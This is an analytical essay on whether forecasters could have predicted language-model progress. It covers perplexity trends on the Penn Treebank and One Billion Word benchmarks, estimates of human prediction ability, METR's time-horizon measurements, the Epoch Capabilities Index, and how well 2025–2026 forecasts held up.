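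## Language model benchmarks before 2017

The speech recognition programs that had stalled by 2010 relied partly on language models, which estimate how likely each word is to come next. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives the example of "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound almost the same, so a program can only choose between them by estimating which one people are more likely to say. Researchers also tested language models without audio, and by the end of 2016 they had published several years of scores. OpenAI later trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same task of predicting the next piece of text, so these scores are the closest thing to a benchmark trend that a forecaster in 2016 could have extended to those models.

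### Perplexity

The usual score is called perplexity. A language model works through a text it has not seen before, and at each point it gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50 to the three words of a text. The product is 1/1,000 and the cube root of 1,000 is 10, so the perplexity is 10. A model that chose among ten equally likely candidates for every word would get the same score. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1.

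The base-two logarithm of perplexity is the number of bits per word, which is 3.3 in this example. A fall in perplexity looks much smaller in bits. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports that combining several models cut perplexity by 35% but bits by only about 10%.

### The scores available in 2016

The standard small test was the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with about a million words for training. Forecasters could find a list of Penn Treebank results going back to 2012 in Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), years before Ho and colleagues compiled their retrospective dataset in 2024. Zoph and Le's own network, designed by a program, had the best score on the list, 62.4. A hand-designed network in *Recurrent Highway Networks*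 (2016) scored 65.4.

In December 2013, Chelba and colleagues released a test a thousand times larger, the One Billion Word benchmark, which consists of news sentences in random order. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, February 2016) reported a large improvement on it using LSTMs.

| Best perplexity by | Penn Treebank | One Billion Word, single model | One Billion Word, several models combined |
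|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 92.0 | – | – |
| 2013 | 92.0 | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| 2014 | 78.4 | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| 2015 | 73.4 | 51.3 | 41.0 |
| 2016 | 62.4 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The rate of improvement on the Penn Treebank depends on the starting point. The perplexity of 92.0 came from a neural network that also used word counts and other aids, and from there the record fell by about 9% a year. A neural network without those aids scored 124.7 in 2012. From that score, perplexity halved in four years, or fell by 16% a year. Either starting point is defensible, since the aids no longer helped much by 2016.

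On the One Billion Word benchmark, the record perplexity for combined models hardly changed for two years, then fell by over 40% in a single paper. A line through the first and last single-model scores falls by 22% a year. But a forecaster would have had to decide whether one large drop indicated a trend, much as with AlexNet.

Compression records were less encouraging. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving shorter codes to likelier characters. Knoll (2014) lists milestones for a family of compression programs called PAQ on the Calgary corpus, a set of files that is about two-thirds text. The compressed size fell from 992,902 bytes in 2000 to 661,811 in December 2003, but the record in January 2014 was still 580,170. The early trend, extended for those ten years, would have given about 200,000. Mahoney wanted a purer test of language, so the *Large Text Compression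 Benchmark* uses a billion bytes of Wikipedia instead.

### What counted as human level

To turn these trends into a date, a forecaster needed to know how well people predict text. The classic measurement came from Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon showed a person part of a passage and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

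The number of guesses shows how a person ranks the possible letters but not how probable they think each one is, so Shannon could only calculate bounds. They were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting the space as a character. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, which gives

perplexity per word = 2^(5.5 × bits per character)

The lower bound is then a perplexity of about 10 and the upper bound about 142. This range is too wide to be much use. A program on Zoph and Le's list that only counted sequences of up to five words scored 141.2, which would already be human level by the upper bound.

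Later estimates of the entropy of English disagreed. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists Cover and King's estimate of 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character, which they obtained by having people bet on the next character. Mahoney thought this was too high because people overrate unlikely events. He simulated Shannon's game with models whose true score he knew and concluded that the entropy was about 1 bit per character, equivalent to a perplexity of 45 per word. Each additional tenth of a bit multiplies the perplexity by almost 1.5, which moves the forecast date by about four years if the record perplexity falls 9% a year.

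Shen and colleagues published another estimate in August 2017, too late for a strict hindcast from 2016. They put human-level perplexity at around 12 and thought language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research to reach it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. People rated sentences from 0, for clearly inhuman, to 3, for clearly human. Shen and colleagues divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s for each language model, fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to perplexity, and extended the curve to the ratio for human writing. Their best model was a small LSTM, so they had to extrapolate far beyond the data, where a cubic fit is unreliable. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the estimate of 12.

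| Level taken as human | Perplexity | Penn Treebank, falling 9% a year | Penn Treebank, falling 16% a year | One Billion Word, falling 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's upper bound | 142 | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| Mahoney, 2006 | 45 | 2020 | 2018 | Already reached |
| Shen and colleagues, 2017 | 12 | 2033 | 2026 | 2019 |
| Shannon's lower bound | 10 | 2035 | 2027 | 2020 |

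These dates are also rough because the texts differ. Shannon took his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and newspaper text is somewhat harder to guess. But researchers had simplified the Penn Treebank text before using it, which made it easier to guess.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored

GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Treebank in February 2019, and GPT-3 scored 20.5 in May 2020 (lower is better). Extending the record from 2016 gives 50 and 44 for those dates, and the steeper line gives 42 and 34, so both models did better than either forecast. The steeper line reaches GPT-3's score in 2023, and the shallower one in 2028.

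Part of this miss comes from the choice of series. The older systems learned from the Penn Treebank's own million words, and as Jozefowicz and colleagues pointed out, the main difficulty was stopping a network from memorising such a small text. The trend therefore measured how much researchers could get out of a million words. OpenAI instead trained its models on an enormous amount of web text, then tested them on the Penn Treebank without training them for it. A better estimate of the slope would not have helped a forecaster predict this change in training.

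On the One Billion Word benchmark, the trend erred in the opposite direction and was too optimistic. It predicted a perplexity of about 14 by early 2019, but GPT-2 scored 42.2, much worse than the LSTM of 2016. A forecaster who followed only this benchmark would have thought GPT-2 was a step backwards.

The LSTM had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own collection of news. Chelba and colleagues also warned from the start that the benchmark could not test how well models use context from earlier sentences, one of GPT-2's strengths, because its sentences were in random order. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) report that scores on the benchmark get worse as the training data gets further in time from its news stories. They argue that researchers should not use news articles to assess language models at all.

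### People turn out to be poor predictors

Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 participants to read random web text and guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and its smallest version beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses stayed near the average.

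Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so human perplexity had to be estimated indirectly. A second group of 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, and said how likely it was that the first was the right one. By this measure, people did worse than a language model with only two layers. Shlegeris and colleagues think this exaggerates the gap, because some participants found the scoring confusing and people are bad at stating probabilities. The first experiment doesn't have that problem, and an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues gave a similar result. In that study, 50 people guessed the next word of a podcast, and their pooled guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

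The "human level" row in a 2016 forecast was therefore probably wrong whichever estimate the forecaster used. Small models passed people at this task well before they could hold a sensible conversation. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 45 in 2019 or earlier, about when a model would match Mahoney's estimate according to the Penn Treebank trends, but it still wrote worse than people.

### What a lower score would let a program do

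Nobody in 2016 could look up what a model with a perplexity of 20 would be able to do. GPT-3 could later translate, answer questions and write short pieces of code after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. A forecaster could not have predicted these abilities from the test scores, partly because perplexity is an average and doesn't show how well a model does on particular tasks.

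Suppose that one word in a thousand is the answer to a factual question. One model cannot answer any of the questions and gives each answer a probability of 1/1,000, while another gives each a probability of 1/2. The second model's loss is lower by log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, on each answer, but by only 0.009 bits per word over the whole text. If the first model's perplexity was 40, the second model's is 39.75, a difference too small to notice on a chart. Most of the score reflects how well a model predicts phrasing and sentence structure, which Shlegeris and colleagues say is not much use in most applications.

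Some abilities would not have affected a model's score. The Penn Treebank is English journalism, so a model could learn French or Python without scoring better on it. To follow a few worked examples, a model needs to use context from more than one sentence, which could not improve its score on the shuffled benchmark.

Researchers in 2016 mostly expected better language models to improve systems built for particular tasks. Zoph and Le tried this with the network component they had used to set a record on Penn Treebank. They put it into Google's translation system, which had been trained on pairs of translated sentences. The system's score rose by 0.5 points on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a 100-point scale, and they called the improvement "not huge". A forecaster who wanted to know how much falling perplexity helped in practice would have found results like this.

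Even perplexity and usefulness were only loosely linked. Chelba and colleagues included a crude counting method called Stupid Backoff, which had a perplexity of 87.9, worse than the best counting method's 67.6. But when they combined all their models and fitted the weights to data, the crude method got a weight of 0.20 and the better one only 0.06.

There were also hints that prediction might be enough by itself. Mahoney had argued in 2006 that a perfect model of text could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. If P gives the probability of any string of text, the probability of answer a to question q is

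P(a | q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

A machine that picks its answers with these probabilities would answer as people do. This describes quite well how people later used GPT-3. But the argument is about a perfect model and gives no way to work out what an imperfect one can do. Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a good enough model from text alone.

Jozefowicz and colleagues mention that by 2015, language models trained on film subtitles could give basic answers to questions about the colours of objects or facts about people. Still, the sentences that their own best models produced in 2016 were fluent but often absurd, such as the claim that coffee and cacao products "can do no harm on the body". A reasonable reader could have concluded that the models had learned to imitate the style of news without learning much about the world.

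### Early evidence that scale helps

Forecasters had evidence that more data would keep improving language software. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, trained several programs to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising when the training text reached a billion words. Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google reported in 2007 that translations kept improving as they trained counting models on up to two trillion words. In 2013 Chelba and colleagues described the importance of data as widely accepted.

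Both early results concern a single narrow task. They support the view that the curve would continue, but provide little evidence about new abilities. Brants and colleagues' method also relied on counting, which Mahoney thought too much data would encourage. He limited his benchmark to a gigabyte partly because a program with far more text could estimate a sentence's probability from how often it occurred, without learning any grammar or facts. This was a sensible worry in 2006, but the methods that later worked used much more text.

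The results on network size are closer to what happened later. Under the heading "Size Matters", Jozefowicz and colleagues write that their best models were the largest that would fit in a graphics chip's memory. Their LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units had perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7, a drop of about a tenth with each doubling. At that rate, two more doublings, to 8,192 units, would give about 35. Their network of that size scored 37.9, or 32.2 with dropout, which guards against memorising. It also differed from the smaller networks in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but anyone reading the paper in 2016 could have noticed the pattern.

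Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published the best-known early study of such patterns in December 2017. They showed that in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, error falls along a power law as training data grows. The study came too late to use in a run from the end of 2016. Someone forecasting GPT-2 at the end of 2017 could have used it, though its results predict a model's error rather than what the model can do.

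### What experts expected in 2016

Forecasters could at least ask experts about abilities directly. In 2016 Katja Grace, who had compiled the 2013 study of algorithmic progress, and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked when AI would be able to do each task on a list, and received 352 responses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the survey the most practical forecast that AI Impacts had produced.

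| Task | Median forecast | Roughly when AI could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2021 |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | By about 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good mark | 2026 | 2022–2023 |

The dates in the last column are judgements, since people can disagree about when AI first managed each task. OpenAI's Codex could write simple programs in 2021, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote respectable school essays in late 2022 and early 2023. By these dates, the researchers' forecasts were one to four years too late, which is good for forecasts made eight to ten years ahead. No one could have derived these dates from the perplexity trends.

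The researchers' forecasts about AI in general were much worse. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. They also expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller in 2049, 23 years after they expected it to write a school essay. The survey asked about each task separately, so it doesn't show whether anyone expected the surprising development, that a single model would write the essays, the code and the translations.

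### The curve, its acceleration and its meaning

A forecaster in 2016 could have extended the Penn Treebank curve for a few years with tolerable results. The predicted perplexity for GPT-3 would have been too high by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, an error of only 17% to 25% in bits per word. But this success depended on picking the right benchmark. Many forecasters would have preferred the One Billion Word benchmark because it was newer and larger and was designed to measure progress.

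The acceleration was harder to see, but there were signs of it. Ciprian Chelba's 2000 thesis, *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, reports a perplexity of 167 for a model that used the previous two words, and an 11% reduction from adding grammar. If the text it used is comparable with the later versions, the record fell by about 4% a year from 2000 to 2012, 9% a year from then to 2016, and 27% a year from then to GPT-3. In 2016 someone could have guessed that the rate would more than double again, which gives a perplexity of 27 at GPT-3's release, much closer to the actual 20.5. Two periods are weak evidence for that guess. Combining the LSTM results on model size with the growth in training compute, which was doubling every five months or so, would have supported it better. The results and the compute figures were public, but apparently nobody combined them.

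Forecasters could not extrapolate from the perplexity curve to performance on tasks the models had not trained for, because no data series linked the two. Jozefowicz and colleagues said they would release their trained models, so a patient researcher could have started such a series by using Mahoney's formula to test them on questions. The first results would probably have been discouraging, because the models had seen only shuffled news sentences.

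## Old models measured on new benchmarks

To track how well language models do useful tasks, researchers have since given old models tests that did not exist when the models came out. A single test is rarely suitable for both old and new models. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a recent set of very hard mathematics problems, while current models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. A series of scores from GPT-2 to the present therefore needs either one new test with tasks of every difficulty or a way to join many short-lived tests on one scale.

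### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built a single new test from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). It measured each task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert one data format into another, and write a program that does it. The hardest take a working day or more.

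Most of the task times come from people who did the tasks, in over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI models and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

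Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, METR fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is how long the task takes people, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is usually four to six times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of an hour might have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. It would then have a 20% chance on a five-hour task, according to the curve. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI models typically finish the tasks they can do several times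 faster than people.

GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across the 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 that METR tested, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending that trend gives a horizon of one working month in about mid-2029.

### How GPT-2 got onto the chart

METR started with models from 2023 and 2024 and tasks that took people at least a minute. Across both years, the time horizon doubled about every six months, but there were few models, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of three months. Older models would have made the estimate more stable, but they could do almost none of the tasks. On the main set of longer tasks, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-3.5 scored 1%.

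Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. They wrote them before running any AI model on them, to avoid favouring tasks with convenient results. GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3 scored 65% and GPT-3.5 scored 95%. Every later model they ran on these tasks scored at least 97%.

The chart therefore joins two series that barely overlap. It shows progress on one-step questions, some multiple choice, up to 2022 and on longer tasks from 2023. METR did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because the model could not take in enough text to work with METR's testing software. METR gave it zeros on those tasks, which is reasonable given GPT-3's score, and found that leaving the zeros out made almost no difference.

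Human time may also mean something different for the short tasks than for the longer ones. METR's own employees did the short tasks, and the clock started after they had read the general instructions. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of the recorded time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this makes the longer tasks look three times too long compared with the short ones, it accounts for 1.6 of the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, and the true doubling time would be about 16% longer.

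The short tasks gave METR a real test of its trend, because it had found the trend before it wrote them. On the longer tasks alone, the horizon doubled every 172 days from 2023 to 2025. Extending that rate back from GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2's measured horizon was 2 seconds, which is quite close given that GPT-4's was about 160 times longer.

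### What a change of tasks did to the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have lengths based on times from people, and the rest are estimates. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because that would have required major software changes, so the long-run trend still uses their old results. That trend hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days on both suites.

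The doubling time for the trend since 2023 changed more, falling from 165 days to 131. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The AI models had not changed, but GPT-5's measured horizon went from 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 59 times.

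A change like this can determine whether a hindcast succeeds. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 already had METR's results for GPT-2 and the newly released GPT-4, drew a line through them on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to o3.

| | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds (old result) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
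| Doubling time between them | 203 days | 222 days |
| Forecast for o3, April 2025 | 73 minutes | 38 minutes |
| METR's estimate for o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |

The forecast is about a fifth too low on the original suite and too low by a factor of three on the revised one. (METR's January list puts o3's horizon on the original suite at 94 minutes, rather than the 110 in its paper.) A line through two points is crude, but equally so for both suites, and the confidence intervals on the individual horizons are wide enough to cover most of the difference. The method would have looked good if this hindcast had been scored in 2025, but much too slow a year later.

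The human times are another source of error, though they seem to affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for the small number of people who did each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Nobody outside METR can check whether it gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would look slower.

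The same proportional increase in human time may not always make a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated task difficulty from the results of 26 models and found that it hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and the end of 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the tasks. If all of it did, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but the record rose from about 40 minutes to about five hours in under a year.

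### Joining many tests on one scale

The other approach needs no new tests. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, took 1,324 published and in-house scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50%. The slope (α) measures how sharply scores rise around that point, and is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. A program then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, so the scale needs an anchor, and WinoGrande is set to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

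Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test with difficulty 0, which makes its capability 0. A later model scores 88% on the same test, and since σ(2) = 0.88, its capability is 2. It also scores 50% on a hard test, so that test has difficulty 2. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 88%, which puts its capability at 4, 4 units above the old model. This example assumes that both slopes are 1. In practice the fit must also estimate the slopes, which requires several models that took both tests, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores.

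On the resulting capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year. The fit used neither dates nor computing power, so it did not force the scores to rise steadily. The scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), and by that conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months.

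Ho and colleagues ran a small hindcast. They extended the trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose the least favourable date they could, because OpenAI was about to release o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every later record in the data belongs to a reasoning model. Whether the underestimate seems slight depends on the scale. When they estimated a break in the trend from the data, it fell in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. A forecast at the earlier rate would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, which is about a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or a factor of 3.5 in time horizons.

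The test was also easier than a real forecast from that date. It apparently uses capability scores from the full dataset, and 17 of the benchmarks used to calculate those scores came out after 1 September 2024. A forecaster at the time would have had to rate the leading models using older benchmarks, and those models already had nearly perfect scores on several of them. The break in April 2024 is also uncertain, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

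Epoch AI keeps the scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before computing the index, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing. On a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, because 40% is a fifth of the way from 25% to 100%. Epoch AI also rescales scores on tests with faulty questions so that the best achievable result is 100%. METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 inputs, so agreement between the index and the horizon is no longer independent evidence for either. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few benchmark scores, so it can't be used for a hindcast from 2010 or 2016.

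### Why a hindcast can't take these series at face value

The simplest problem is that forecasters in 2020 had no time-horizon measurements. METR published its first horizons in March 2025, and Kwa and colleagues build on a 2023 proposal to measure AI by the length of human tasks. A forecaster in 2020 could have tried GPT-3 on small programming questions, but would have had no reason to time people on them and no earlier horizon to compare with. Using METR's chart in a run from 2020 is therefore look-ahead bias, even if the models on it had been released by then.

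The choice of tasks also introduces hindsight. A model can solve all of METR's longer tasks by typing commands, without a mouse, and most of them need no images. Kwa and colleagues say they favoured text because current models are relatively good at it. In 2016, when the most admired AI systems played Go and Atari games, a designer would more likely have filled a general test with games, robots and photographs, and GPT-2 would have looked unpromising. Some benchmarks have the opposite bias because their makers kept only the questions that the best models of the day got wrong. This makes those models look worse than they were and can exaggerate later progress.

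Benchmarks give little information about models far below their difficulty. Under the joint scale's equation, a model 5 units below a benchmark with a slope of 1 scores 0.7%, and one 8 units below scores 0.03%. On a test with 100 questions, both will probably get zero. The fit can then show that both models are weak, but not which is weaker or by how much. Easier tests solve this, but they change what the series measures, as METR's short tasks did.

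Old models also did not get the same engineering help. METR spent two to three weeks each on getting good results from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the rest. The software used to run a model also affects its measured horizon. When METR moved to a new testing system and ran the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The ratio between the two grew from 13 to 27, though some of that increase is noise. For GPT-3, METR used a substitute that OpenAI describes as equivalent, because the original is no longer available.

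Putting more effort into testing the old models would make the comparison between models fairer, but not the hindcast. Since 2020, people have learned to get more out of a language model by asking it to write out its reasoning and by letting it run commands and read the results. GPT-3's score with those techniques shows what it could have done in 2020 if its users had known how to use it, while its score without them is closer to what people at the time would have seen. A forecaster needs the lower score to reconstruct what people expected then and the higher one to measure progress in the models themselves.

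Finally, newer models may have seen the answers. Many of the tests in the joint scale have been public for years, so a model trained on web text from 2025 could have seen the questions and discussions of them. GPT-2 could not have, so any such leak makes progress look too fast. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but their descriptions are public. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, because only six tasks took people two to four hours and most of them came from such contests. The post gives no evidence that any developer has done this. In a small but reassuring check, METR also tried three models on a handful of unpublished problems from its own code and got results consistent with the main suite.

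### Forecasts made in advance

Forecasts published in advance can help test whether back-measured series exaggerate past progress because of convenient tasks or leaked answers. If the series do exaggerate it, forecasts that extend them should be too high, but in 2025 and 2026 most such forecasts were too low.

METR's own trend is the clearest example. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, a doubling every 207 days gives about five hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. A doubling every four months, the pace that results from the 2024 models had tentatively suggested, would have given about ten hours.

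On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

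A 12-hour horizon in February does not strictly refute a forecast of 24 hours for December. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks left that the model could not do. Cotra relied more on the raw results. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. She found it implausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

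METR's old suite can't settle the matter. METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in a progress report that February, and from May METR's chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much for very long tasks. One person has to fix a one-hour bug from start to finish, but a team can split a project of several months into pieces of a week or two. If AI models can do the pieces and manage the splitting, a horizon of 80 hours might be enough for projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project.

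Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored forecasts he had made in 2025. His misses are larger than Cotra's and easier to check.

| Outcome | Todd's forecast, August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
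| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026, and on track in October |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel he forecast with. He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also read the scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small when it takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

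The score equation shows why that second mistake can cause large forecasting errors. If α × (C − D) rises steadily from −3 to −1 to 1 to 3, the score goes from 5% to 27% to 73% to 95%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores predicts 49% and 71% for the next two. Forecasters of ImageNet in 2011 faced the same choice of axis, but there the straight line happened to be more accurate.

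Some expectations of a faster trend were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were rapidly scaling up training on problems with checkable answers. GPT-5, the best model that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. By his estimate, the doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The trend was faster, but the jump he had considered possible did not occur.

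The Epoch Capabilities Index has also recently risen above its trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that is higher than the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. These six forecasts all concern the same two years and largely the same few developers, so they are closer to one observation than to six. Still, they make it hard to argue that back-measured series led forecasters to overestimate progress on the benchmarks themselves.

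### Benchmark tasks and real work

Benchmark horizons could still have led forecasters to expect too much of AI outside the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, who writes on technology trends, compared these horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs in their own research work. He found that the 80% success horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he infers a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

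The larger ratios deserve less weight. The 26.7-hour horizon was converted from an index score rather than measured, and it lies beyond the range where METR's suite was reliable. A month later, Todd thought the same measure was on course to reach 6 hours by the end of the year, less than a quarter of that figure. The ratios of 33 and 41 also depend on a conversion, but each compares two figures of the same kind.

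METR's paper gives reasons to expect a gap of roughly that kind. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's code than its maintainers did, because the contractors first had to learn the code. One task took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and AI models failed at it in all 30 attempts. A two-hour horizon in contractors' time might therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes in an experienced employee's time. If OpenAI measured tasks by how long its own staff take, this could explain much of the factor of 33.

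The rest could come from messiness. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as unclear goals, limited resources or irreversible mistakes. The average task had 3.2 of these features, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Naam similarly argues that automatically graded tests will leave out the work that is hardest to judge.

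Forecasts depend heavily on whether the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which delays any given horizon by about three years at METR's original rate and by less than two at a doubling every four months. If real-work horizons also grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Naam says they do, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. This seriously challenges the extrapolations, but the OpenAI record covers only four months at one company. METR found no such divergence between 2023 and 2025, when success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half. However, none of its tasks had more than 8 of the 16 messiness features, so it had no data on work as messy as research.

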